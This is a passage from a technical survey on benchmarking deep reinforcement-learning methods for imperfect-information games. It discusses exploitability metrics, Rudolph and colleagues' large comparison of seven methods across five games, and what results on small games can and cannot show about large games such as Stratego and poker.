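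Final exploitability, reported alongside the full learning curve, is therefore the best default for comparing methods on these games. If the last policy fluctuates a lot, averaging the exploitability scores of several late checkpoints chosen in advance gives a steadier number.

### Combining games with different payoffs

An exploitability of 0.05 is a much better result in Leduc poker, where uniformly random play scores about 2.37, than in Kuhn poker, where it scores 0.458. Dividing each score by the exploitability of random play puts both games on one scale, where 0 is equilibrium and 1 is random play. The 0.05 becomes 0.02 in Leduc and 0.11 in Kuhn. A score can exceed 1, because a trained policy can be more exploitable than random play.

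Dividing by a baseline method's score instead can produce contradictory rankings. Suppose method A has half of method B's exploitability in one game and twice as much in another. A's average ratio to B is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, which makes A look 25% worse, but B's average ratio to A is also 1.25. The *geometric mean*, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1 whichever method is the baseline. But it treats an improvement from 0.002 to 0.001 as equal to one from 0.2 to 0.1, and it fails if a run reaches exactly zero exploitability.

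Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another, averaged over tasks. It doesn't require scores from different tasks to be on a common scale, but it ignores how large the difference is. On the Procgen games, they found that several methods published as improvements on earlier ones had only a 50–70% chance of beating them.

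A combined score should always come with the separate result for each game. With five games, one unusual game can determine the average.

### Log and square-root axes

Exploitability can range from 1 for a failed run to below 0.001 for a tabular solver, so a linear axis squeezes all the good results together. The table shows how far apart two pairs of scores would be on a chart 10 centimetres tall. The logarithmic axis runs from 0.001 to 1, and the others from 0 to 1.

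| Axis | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 mm | 50 mm |
| Square root | 4 mm | 29 mm |
| Logarithmic | 10 mm | 10 mm |

A logarithmic axis is best for comparing methods that all get close to equilibrium, because equal distances represent equal ratios. But it can't show zero, and it magnifies small fluctuations near zero. A square-root axis includes zero and still separates the good scores, so it is a sensible choice for box plots that include failed runs. Rudolph and colleagues use one for their box plots.

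### A checklist for judging a table

The right-hand column applies each check to Maidment and colleagues' main results, which compare EMAgnet with two versions of PPO on nine games.

| What to check | What to look for | EMAgnet results |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning budget | The same number of configurations and seeds for every method | 700 configurations with three seeds each |
| Final seeds | New seeds, separate from the tuning seeds | 24 seeds, but the paper doesn't say whether they are new |
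| Intervals | A stated type, and enough seeds for the claimed difference | 95% t intervals in the table, standard errors in the plots |
| Number of comparisons | A correction, or few comparisons | Significance at the 5% level on nine games, with no correction mentioned |
| Policy scored | One per method, chosen in advance | Two for EMAgnet and one for each baseline, although both EMAgnet policies score 0.013 on Kuhn poker |
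| Checkpoint | The same rule for every method, preferably the final step | Final exploitability throughout |
| Scale | Exploitability or NashConv stated, with the score of random play | Exploitability, without random play |
| Ease of tuning | The spread over all configurations | Only the best configuration of each method |
| Failed runs | All seeds included, with any collapses counted | Means over all 24 seeds, without a count of collapses |

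## A large comparison worked through: seven methods, five games, 7,000 runs

To test their policy gradient hypothesis, Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of these methods by exact exploitability. They trained NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, PPO, PPG and MMD on the five larger games with exact scores. The 7,000 runs took about 345,000 CPU-hours. None of NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD outperformed the three general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD).

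The first version of the study, from 2025, covered only the four board games. The 2026 version, which appeared at the ICLR conference, adds two-dice Liar's Dice, which hides dice rolls instead of moves. The policy-gradient methods also came out ahead in this different kind of game.

### Two rounds of runs

In the first round, Rudolph and colleagues ran 50 random configurations of each method on each game with three seeds, a total of 50 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 5,250 runs. In the second round, they took each method's five best configurations on each game, ranked by average final exploitability, and ran them with ten new seeds. That added 5 × 10 × 7 × 5 = 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million moves and used the Adam optimiser and a network with three layers of 512 units.

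To make a configuration, they multiplied most of a method's default settings by independent random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. Where multiplying could push a setting outside its allowed range of 0 to 1, they used the random number as an exponent on the default instead. A default of 0.1 could then become anything from 0.75 down to 0.00000001, which is a wide but very lopsided range.

The new seeds remove the selection bias that comes from reporting the runs used for tuning. For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues then pool all 50 second-round runs in one box plot. Pooling favours a method with five good configurations over one with a single excellent configuration, but they also plot each method's best configuration separately.

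### Results on each game

Most of the exploitability results appear only as box plots. The policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them in a few cases but usually trailed. PSRO did badly on abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. On classical Dark Hex, several PSRO configurations found an equilibrium with some seeds and failed with others. ESCHER was far behind in all five games.

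Only PSRO has published figures for the first round. On each of the four board games, the 10th percentile of its exploitability was between 0.72 and 0.80, so 90% of its configurations were at least that exploitable. The median was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 means that a best response wins every game.

The study also includes exact head-to-head results. Each entry below is PPO's average return against another method when each side moves first half the time.

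| Game | MMD | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Liar's Dice has no draws, so a return of 0.49 means PPO won about three quarters of its games against PSRO, and 0.09 means it won about 55% against NFSP. The published table has no row for R-NaD, although its caption mentions the method.

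The head-to-head results agree with the exploitability ranking and contain no cycles, although cycles are possible in such comparisons. But the order among the weaker methods changes between games. For example, PSRO narrowly beat ESCHER on classical Dark Hex and lost to it by 0.34 on Liar's Dice.

In the 2025 version, Rudolph and colleagues also played each method against a near-equilibrium policy from a tabular solver. Against PSRO, the policy-gradient methods generally won more than this policy did, possibly because the entropy bonus keeps every action in use during training, so the network is trained to reply to mistakes that an equilibrium opponent never makes. A tabular solver's policy can reply poorly to those mistakes without being more exploitable.

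### The entropy coefficient

The three policy-gradient methods used seven values of the entropy coefficient, from 0.00625 to 0.4. Across the five games, each value came up in roughly 107 configurations. Average exploitability was lowest at values between 0.05 and 0.2. The program drew every setting independently, as in a randomised trial, so the other settings were no better on average at 0.1 than at 0.0125.

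Rudolph and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict exploitability from the settings and measured how much its predictions depended on each setting. The entropy coefficient ranked first in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy-gradient method and game. The exceptions were PPG and MMD on classical Dark Hex, where the learning rate ranked first and the entropy coefficient second.

The popular libraries default to much lower values:

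| Library | Default entropy coefficient for PPO |
|---|---|
| Stable Baselines, RLlib | 0 |
| CleanRL | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| RL-Games, Tianshou | 0 or 0.01 |
| OpenSpiel, PufferLib | 0.01 |

This fits the suspicion that PPO looked like a weak baseline for about a decade because it was poorly tuned. Researchers proposing a new method may have compared it with a library version of PPO that had too little entropy regularization to stop the cycling, and later papers could then cite PPO's failure.

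The explanation is plausible, but Rudolph and colleagues don't test it directly and say only that their results are consistent with it. A direct test would rerun the PPO baseline from an older paper and change only the entropy coefficient. The explanation also requires that earlier researchers tuned PPO lightly, because even if the sweep had started from OpenSpiel's 0.01, around seven of its 50 configurations would have had an entropy coefficient of 0.08, which is high enough.

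The range of 0.05 to 0.2 may not carry over to programs that, unlike the study's, don't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

### Where the defaults came from

Every sweep was centred on a default, so a method with a poor default started at a disadvantage. The table shows where the defaults came from, how many settings Rudolph and colleagues swept, and the resulting range of learning rates.

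| Method | Source of the defaults | Settings swept | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | OpenSpiel's example for Leduc poker | 13 | 0.00125 to 0.08 |
| PSRO | OpenSpiel's examples and default values | 8 | 0.00125 to 0.08 |
| ESCHER | Its authors' settings for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 4×4 Dark Hex | 9 | 0.000125 to 0.008 |
| R-NaD | OpenSpiel's default values | 7 | 0.000006 to 0.0004 |
| PPO | OpenSpiel, with entropy from the MMD paper | 8 | 0.00003 to 0.002 |
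| PPG | As PPO, plus CleanRL and the PPG paper | 15 | As PPO |
| MMD | As PPO, plus the MMD paper | 9 | As PPO |

The number of tunable settings doesn't explain the ranking. PPG had the most and did as well as PPO, while R-NaD had the fewest and did worse.

A more serious concern is that some methods' defaults came from games more like the study's five than others' did. The most important setting for the policy-gradient methods came from the MMD paper, whose deep-learning test used two of the five games, abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. NFSP's defaults came from Leduc poker, and each of the five games has at least 6,000 times as many information states as Leduc. ESCHER did badly even though its defaults came from very similar games.

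NFSP and PSRO may also have had learning rates that were too high. Their default of 0.01 came from example code, but Rudolph and colleagues used Adam for every method. Adam's usual default is 0.001, which is below the range searched for either method. The best-response network's learning rate was also among NFSP's three most influential settings in all five games. This doesn't prove that lower rates would have helped, but they would be the first thing to try.

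R-NaD's sweep has a different problem. The method depends on periodically replacing its reference policy. The default interval is 50,000, which OpenSpiel's code counts in network updates, each on a new batch of 256 samples. If Rudolph and colleagues kept that convention, a run of 10 million moves had at most 39,000 updates, so with default settings it would have ended before the first replacement. Of the 49 combinations of batch size and interval in the sweep, 21 would allow at least one replacement, or only 10 if a sample is a whole game of at least five moves. Many of the R-NaD runs may therefore have kept their untrained starting network as the reference throughout, which would remove the method's main advantage.

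### What the sweep left fixed

The policy-gradient methods always used a decaying learning rate and a constant entropy coefficient. The published settings for NFSP, PSRO and R-NaD include no learning-rate decay. This matters most for R-NaD because, like PPO, it aims for a good last iterate, and a falling learning rate removes noise just before the final score.

The constant entropy coefficient probably held the policy-gradient methods back, since a fixed pull towards uniform play leaves an error that more training can't remove. The original MMD work used a schedule, but the study replaced it with constants, so it can't show whether a good schedule would have widened the lead.

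The sweep varied the rollout length from 16 to 1,024 moves in each of eight parallel games, so the batch size ranged from 128 to 8,192 moves. It kept the discount factor at 0.99 for the policy-gradient methods, which makes a win eight steps later worth 8% less during training. This is a slight handicap because the games themselves don't reward quick wins.

NFSP and PSRO trained separate networks for the two players, while the other five methods trained one network for both. Each NFSP or PSRO network therefore learned from about half as much data. In Liar's Dice, where both players face similar decisions, sharing a network may be an advantage.

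The similar results for PPO, PPG and MMD are also weaker evidence than three independent successes would be. Rudolph and colleagues built MMD by adding one term to their PPO code, a penalty on moving away from the current policy, and kept PPO's clipping. The penalty's coefficient ranked seventh of nine settings in importance on Liar's Dice and classical Dark Hex, and second on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The experiment shows that PPO works about as well with the penalty as without it, but not whether the penalty could replace clipping.

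Three of the researchers had a stake in the methods they compared. Samuel Sokota led the original work on MMD, with J. Zico Kolter as a co-author, and Gabriele Farina is a co-author of ESCHER. The team acknowledge that readers should scrutinise how they tuned the methods they expected to lose. They released their code and included every run in the paper. They also reproduced earlier results for NFSP on Leduc poker and for MMD on two of the board games. They report no similar check for PSRO, although they replaced its learning agent with a different implementation.

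### Ten million steps and one version per family

Rudolph and colleagues see their results as clear support for the policy gradient hypothesis but don't claim to have established it. They point out that four of the five games are fairly similar, and don't expect the same ranking in every hidden-information game. They also tested only the original NFSP, the original PSRO and one recent deep version of CFR, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO.

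Their other main caveat is that the hyperparameter sweep may have missed good settings for the losing methods, which might lie far from the defaults or require several changes at once. The sweep also left out non-numeric choices, such as PSRO's rule for weighting opponents.

Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability would keep falling for every method after 10 million steps. The study therefore measures which method reaches the lowest exploitability on that fairly small budget. This suits PPO, which needs no average policy and improves from the first batch, better than PSRO, which has to train a new network in every round.

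In the extra PSRO sweep, longer oracle training made the results worse on all four board games at this budget of ten million moves. A game on a 3×3 board lasts at least five moves, so at the sweep's longest setting, 160,000 games per oracle, training one oracle for each player takes at least 1.6 million moves. The budget then allows at most six rounds, so the sweep gives little evidence about how PSRO performs with both longer training and many rounds.

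### Next to the tabular solvers

Results from tabular solvers on the same games help show whether a deep method performs poorly because of its underlying algorithm or its neural implementation. The table compares the best tabular solver after 512 iterations with two deep methods. The MMD figures are lower bounds on exploitability because they come from the implementation check, which used trained exploiters.

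| Game | Best tabular solver | MMD, trained exploiter | PSRO, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 (fictitious play) | not reported | 0.72 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0006 (predictive CFR⁺) | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0004 (discounted CFR) | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0004 (discounted CFR) | not reported | 0.80 |

Fictitious play did best on classical Dark Hex, where player 1 has a deterministic winning policy, but every solver came within a millionth of equilibrium. On abrupt Dark Hex, fictitious play's exploitability was still 0.193 after 512 exact best responses computed over the whole game. PPG later reached about 0.12 there in experiments by Fan and Farina. NFSP's weakness on abrupt Dark Hex may therefore come partly from fictitious play, which is slow even without neural networks.

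Plain CFR reached 0.030 on abrupt Dark Hex and the best variants reached about 0.001, so the algorithm underlying ESCHER works very well. ESCHER's poor result, by contrast, must come from the neural version's sampling, value network or settings. A better deep version of CFR could still beat PPO, and the study's result for ESCHER is weak evidence against the whole family.

The tabular solvers covered far more of each game than the deep methods did. On abrupt Dark Hex, 512 passes make about 15 trillion visits to game states, 1.5 million times the number of moves in a deep run. But if each pass takes about as much compute as an exact scoring run (47 seconds on 24 cores), the solver needs only around 160 core-hours, little more than three average deep runs. Deep learning is not the best way to solve these games, so the comparison is useful mainly for choosing a method for larger ones.

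### What later papers found

Yu and colleagues confirmed much of the ranking under different conditions. They trained for about a billion moves on most games, a hundred times the budget of the 7,000-run study, and used PPO to train the best responses in NFSP and PSRO. NFSP and PSRO still often learned more slowly than NashPG, and in some games they never caught up with the regularised methods. In head-to-head play on five-dice Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em, NashPG beat NFSP by 0.12 to 0.17 per game and PSRO by 0.09 to 0.15.

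This makes it less likely that PSRO and NFSP lost only because of short runs or a poor best-response learner. They may still have had poor settings, because Yu and colleagues used shared settings for all methods instead of running a separate sweep for each. Yu and colleagues also left out the CFR-based methods, partly because Rudolph and colleagues had found them weaker. ESCHER's poor result at 10 million steps is therefore already affecting which baselines later papers include.

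Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD did badly because of its update rule, NeuRD, which has had much less engineering work than PPO. They tested this by replacing NeuRD with PPO while keeping R-NaD's reward transformation and changing reference. In the larger games, this closed most of the gap to NashPG, and in some cases all of it, but in Kuhn and Leduc poker it sometimes made R-NaD worse. The results support the part of the hypothesis that credits PPO's update, and they show that R-NaD's changing reference isn't the problem.

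Holeček and Lisý found that R-NaD was much harder to exploit in 13-card Goofspiel than MMD, which they hadn't tuned for the game. This fits the caveat that the ranking may change with the type of game. They trained ten exploiters per policy, and the full ranking of methods was the same whether they used the strongest exploiter or the average of all ten.

Fan and Farina got better results from PPO, PPG and MMD than the study did, and longer training may explain part of the improvement. They trained on about 4.1 million games, or at least 20 million moves on the 3×3 boards, twice the study's budget. These results suggest that the study underestimates what policy gradients can do, but they don't show whether NFSP, PSRO or ESCHER would have improved as much with the same extra training.

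*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), on takeover auctions, still takes the older view that the last iterate of policy gradient cycles in two-player zero-sum games, so it scores an average of the late policies. That view holds without enough regularisation, but Rudolph and colleagues got good last iterates with a strong entropy bonus. The auction study also swept the learning rate only for its policy-gradient methods and left Deep CFR and NFSP near their recommended settings, which favours policy gradients.

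In BluffJAX, Reddi and colleagues use NFSP with a PPO learner as the baseline for most of their games. In heads-up Texas hold'em, their NFSP agents usually failed to break even against ReBeL, a method that combines reinforcement learning with search, despite training on twice as many samples.

*FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, appears to cite the study as evidence for well-tuned entropy schedules. The study kept the entropy coefficient constant, so it can't support that claim. In the benchmark's own runs, PPO did about equally well with and without a schedule, at least against two simple scripted opponents.

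The developers of NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER don't seem to have published a direct reply to the study. A fair reply would be possible but would take a lot of computing time. Under the same protocol, a new variant of PSRO would need 150 tuning runs and 50 final runs on each of the five games, or 1,000 runs in total. At the study's average CPU time per run, that is about 49,000 CPU-hours.

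## What results on small games can and cannot show

In Kuhn and Leduc poker, exploitability can be computed exactly, so it measures how far a trained policy is from equilibrium without depending on the strength of a learned exploiter. Computing it throughout a run shows whether a method settles, drifts or cycles when it visits every information state many times. It also exposes bugs, because tabular solvers have already solved these games to many decimal places. These results do not show whether the same method would play well in a game with 10²⁰ information states.

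### Visits per information state

Rudolph and colleagues argue that small and large games pose different problems. In a small game, a method has to find almost exactly the right probabilities for a few recurring information states. In a large game, it has to play well in a huge number of information states it never saw in training, but its probabilities there don't have to match an equilibrium closely. The table divides a budget of 10 million moves evenly among the information states of six games.

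| Game | Information states | Average visits in 10 million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 833,000 |
| Goofspiel, four cards, fixed prize order | 162 | 62,000 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 10,700 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 24,576 | 407 |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.64 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.37 |

In abrupt Dark Hex, such a run misses at least 63% of the information states, and the network's choices in those states depend entirely on what it learned in the others. In five-dice Liar's Dice, a run of a billion moves can visit at most one in every 290 billion information states.

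Actual visits are far from even, so one-die Liar's Dice is harder than its average suggests. If both players choose at random among their legal moves, they make the eleven lowest claims in order about once in 2.9 billion games, yet the next player still has a real decision to make. Liar's Dice therefore tests generalisation a little, in rarely reached positions, and the three smaller games barely test it.

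*Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a neural version of CFR that reached an exploitability below 0.1 within 1,000 iterations while sampling only 3% to 13% of the information states in each iteration. Each iteration draws a new sample, so at 3% an average information state comes up about 30 times in 1,000 iterations. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the networks tolerate sparse updates, and it is weaker evidence of generalisation than the low sampling rates suggest.

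A better test withholds some information states for the whole run. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) does this in Leduc poker. Deep CFR got worse in every scenario, and so did variants that split the learning problem among several models, though the variants still beat Deep CFR. Exact scoring still works because the scoring program can query the network's policy in the withheld states too. A useful baseline is a table that plays uniformly wherever it has no data, since a network that can't beat it has learned nothing transferable about Leduc poker.

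The same paper replaced Deep CFR's neural networks with LightGBM, a library that fits large collections of decision trees. Exploitability fell in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and four-card Goofspiel. Decision trees fit modest tables of numbers very well, and these games may require nothing more, so the result is weak evidence for using decision trees in a game like Stratego.

### A ranking that reversed as games grew

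The clearest evidence that results on small games can be misleading comes from Yu and colleagues, who replaced R-NaD's update rule, NeuRD, with PPO. The change closed most of the gap to NashPG in the larger games but sometimes made R-NaD worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker. They ran both versions with five seeds and a regularisation strength of 0.2.

In the larger games, the original R-NaD lost to NashPG by wide margins of 0.163 per game in five-dice Liar's Dice, 0.107 in Battleship and 0.104 in no-limit Texas hold'em. A researcher who tested only on Kuhn and Leduc would probably have kept NeuRD and dropped the better method.

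Yu and colleagues think that learning in the smallest games is already stable, so the theoretical structure of the update matters more than PPO's practical safeguards. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the networks also varied, from simple ones in some games to transformers or convolutional networks in others. They also chose the regularisation strength from a sweep on Kuhn and Leduc that included the original R-NaD but not the PPO version, which may have put the PPO version at a disadvantage in those two games. The ranking of two update rules can reverse between Leduc poker and larger games, but the reasons are still unclear.

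Kubicek and colleagues saw another ranking change among methods that continue training during play. One method assumes that the opponent has followed a known policy so far. Another, *resolving*, lets the opponent either continue from the current position or leave it for a fixed payoff, which protects the player if the opponent has not followed that policy. In five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a tiny version of Battleship, resolving reduced exploitability the most when the starting policy was weak. In large games, the method that assumes a known policy often won more.

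But the measure changed too, because Kubicek and colleagues had to judge the large games by head-to-head play, which they call an imperfect proxy for exploitability. Their opponents were trained with the same algorithm and a different seed, so they probably behaved much as the trusting method assumed. An opponent that tried to exploit that assumption might have reversed the result again.

### What small games make possible

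The obvious argument for small games is that they take much less compute, so methods can be tested more thoroughly. The EMAgnet study trained 700 configurations of each method with three seeds on nine small games, which would take far too much compute in Stratego. Even a narrow question takes a lot of compute in a large game. In one of the more careful large-scale experiments, Straka and colleagues used the strategy game Generals.io to test whether to train only on the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. They compared keeping 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the moves, with five runs of each setting. Each run took 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a total of 480 hours.

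Filtering helped overall, with 13 of the 15 filtered runs finishing above every unfiltered run. But 20 processor-days were not enough to show that the 25% setting, which the final agent used, was better than no filtering (p = 0.08), because one of its five seeds ended low. In Leduc poker, it would have been easy to run another 20 seeds.

Small games also help researchers check the tools they need for large ones. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained exploiters that combine reinforcement learning with search. They first confirmed on small games that the exploiters' winnings converged to the exact exploitability. In large games, the exploiters then learned to exploit weak agents and strong ones, including an AlphaZero agent.

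Small games are good for ruling out methods that don't work but poor for choosing among those that do. If a method keeps cycling in matching pennies at every reasonable setting, a bigger network won't fix it. But a method that comes second in Leduc poker may still be the best choice for Battleship, as the PPO version of R-NaD was.

### Matches in Stratego, Generals.io, dou dizhu and poker

Regularised policy gradients grew out of work on small games and have since done very well in games far too large to score exactly. The best-known example is Ataraxos. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes how it lowers its regularisation and update size together, following the original work on magnetic mirror descent.

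| Game | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Visitors at the 2025 world championship | 38 wins, 2 losses |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated players | 189 wins, 67 losses |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | All rated opponents over two months | 946 wins in 1,147 games |
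| Dou dizhu | VRPO | PerfectDou, the previous best program | +0.152 ± 0.004 per deal |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | VRPO | Slumbot | +0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand |

Each row is a different kind of evidence. The Stratego series comes closest to measuring exploitability. The organisers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him $100 for every win and $50 for every draw on top of a $1,000 fee, so he had good reason to look for weaknesses. If the two had been evenly matched and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 series. The games weren't independent, as the paper acknowledges, because he could change his play from one to the next. Still, 20 games is very few for finding a flaw, and a trained exploiter would play millions.

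On Generals.io, one strong human player, Mithraaaa, played 256 games against the same frozen network and won 26% of them, so any weakness that was easy to find and use repeatedly would probably have shown up. The agent's overall record on the public ladder is less informative about such weaknesses, since most opponents met it only a few times. Straka and colleagues also recomputed the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. The agent came first under every formula, but the estimated chance that another player was at least as strong ranged from 0.3% to 25%, depending on the formula and on how heavily it weighted recent games.

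Online rankings can also overstate a program's strength. For example, DeepNash ranked in the top three on Gravon, a result DeepMind (2022) publicised. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who co-wrote the DeepNash paper (Perolat and colleagues), expected it to do very well at a world championship. But according to the Ataraxos team, human players remained ahead of every program until Ataraxos.

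Matches between programs allow much larger samples, but the opponent never adapts. Fan and Farina played 100,000 duplicate deals of dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against two partners, and VRPO clearly beat PerfectDou. Hold'em is much noisier. If the 0.019 reported for hold'em is a standard error, as it is in their dou dizhu table, a single hand has a standard deviation of about 19 big blinds. Even after a million hands, the 95% interval for the average win then runs from slightly below zero to 0.07 big blinds per hand.

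VRPO also provides the most direct evidence that results on games small enough to measure exactly carry over to large ones. Fan and Farina used the same network design and hyperparameters for both, changing only the number of iterations and the batch size. In exact measurements on abrupt Dark Hex and two other games, VRPO did better than PPO with a critic that sees hidden information. It also beat PerfectDou, which was trained with that kind of PPO. But the three smaller games each had over 20 million information states, so this supports tuning on mid-sized games more than tuning on Leduc.

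These successes don't show that regularised policy gradients are the best method for large games, because none of the three teams put equal effort into training NFSP, PSRO or a deep version of CFR. Ataraxos searches during play, using a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so its wins can't be credited to self-play training alone. Slumbot, which VRPO barely beat, is based on CFR, the family whose deep versions did worst in the 7,000-run comparison.

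### Which equilibrium training picks

Exploitability is zero at every equilibrium, but a training run can end at only one of them. In Kuhn poker, each equilibrium has its own value of *b*, the probability that player 1 bluffs with the jack. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, showed that the reference policy largely determines which value training reaches.

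Leal used R-NaD-style training that resets the reference at intervals. Starting from a uniform reference, all 20 runs on Kuhn poker ended within a few thousandths of *b* = 0.183, close to the most random equilibrium (*b* = 0.201). When the reference started at a chosen equilibrium, training stayed there. Across Kuhn poker and four small matrix games, the final probability differed from that of the chosen equilibrium by 0.007 on average, with a median NashConv of 0.00005. The initial policy did not influence which equilibrium training reached.

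Leal prominently reports the method's limits. In one matrix game, requesting a probability of 0.32 produced 0.186, which is an equilibrium but not the requested one. Using a fixed reference that wasn't itself an equilibrium raised NashConv by 0.08 to 0.25. The default step size also failed in several of the matrix games. In one of them, runs with different seeds came very close to different equilibria, and a single run in an earlier version of the study had reached the predicted one by luck. Leal could detect this only because the complete set of equilibria was known.

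As calculated earlier, the higher *b* is, the more a first-seat equilibrium player wins from an opponent who never bets or calls. At Leal's *b* = 0.183, the player wins 0.12 chips per hand. Two methods with perfect exploitability scores could therefore earn very different amounts from this opponent because they used different references. A paper that compares winnings against weak Kuhn players should report each method's *b*.

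Adapting to the opponent earns more than picking the right equilibrium. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* uses earlier hands against the same opponent. In Kuhn poker it earned about 0.38 big blinds per hand from the weak players in its training set, close to the 0.406 that best responses earn, while an agent trained only by self-play earned about 0.03. In Leduc poker the two agents earned about 1.0 and 0.5, respectively.

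### More players and shared interests

Fan and Farina define exploitability for any number of players as the average amount that each could gain by changing only their own policy. With three players, zero exploitability no longer protects a player if the other two coordinate. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is zero. But if two players agree on the same random choice each game, the third differs from them in half the games and loses one point per game on average, whatever policy the third player uses.

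When players share interests, an equilibrium with zero exploitability can still score poorly. If two partners each choose A or B and earn 10 points when both choose A, 1 point when both choose B and nothing otherwise, always choosing B is such an equilibrium, though it earns a tenth of what they could have. Players from different pairs may also fail together, even if each pair was perfectly trained. If matching on either letter earns 10 points, one pair may settle on A and another on B, and a player from each will score nothing as partners.

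Kujur compared what happens in competitive and cooperative games when one player permanently loses some actions midway through self-play. In Kuhn poker, the agents learned with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. When player 1 could no longer bet or call, that player's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 chips per hand. When player 1 lost only the opening bet, the average was −0.065. Kujur calls the large drop a collapse and found it with six learning algorithms.

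When one player in Kuhn poker can only pass and then fold, that player loses one chip whenever the opponent bets, so the changed game is worth −1 to them. Self-play found a nearly optimal strategy for this game, while an opponent who kept the equilibrium policy from the original game won only about 0.22 chips. Exploitability applies to one set of rules, so a policy that is almost unexploitable in Kuhn poker carries no guarantee if the rules change, even if the change affects only one player.

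Kujur's coordination game gave a milder result. Two agents chose among three actions in each of ten rounds and scored a point whenever both matched a target. Forcing one agent to repeat a single action lowered the team's score only from 1.57 to 1.44. Kujur takes this as a sign that cooperative games degrade without collapsing. But random play would score about 1.11 and perfect play 10, so the agents were barely coordinating before the change and there was little coordination to lose. The study also has a single author, uses small games, and proves its results only for the zero-sum case.

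For cooperative games, it makes more sense to compare the team's score with the best achievable score and to test each agent with partners from other training runs. The Ataraxos team evaluated their Hanabi program by its score because the players share one result.

### Claims that four small games can support

Suppose a paper tests a new method on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, one-die Liar's Dice and small Goofspiel, with a matched sweep and fresh seeds for the final runs.

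| Claim | Supported? | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The method has lower exploitability than tuned PPO on these games at this budget | Yes | Nothing |
| Its last policy gets close to equilibrium without averaging | Yes, for the tested settings | A proof, for games in general |
| The older method fails to converge | Yes, if the sweep was wide enough | Nothing |
| It generalises better to unseen situations | No | Withheld information states, or mid-sized games |
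| It scales to large games | No | Exact scores on mid-sized games, then trained exploiters or matches |
| It wins more against people or weak programs | No | Matches against them |
| It works with three players or with partners | No | Tests in those games, with other measures |

An abstract can claim "lower exploitability than tuned PPO on four games with up to 24,576 information states", which readers can check, but the same data don't justify "state of the art in imperfect-information games". The easiest way to strengthen the evidence is to run the method, with its settings unchanged, on two-dice Liar's Dice and abrupt Dark Hex, where scoring a policy exactly takes less than two minutes.
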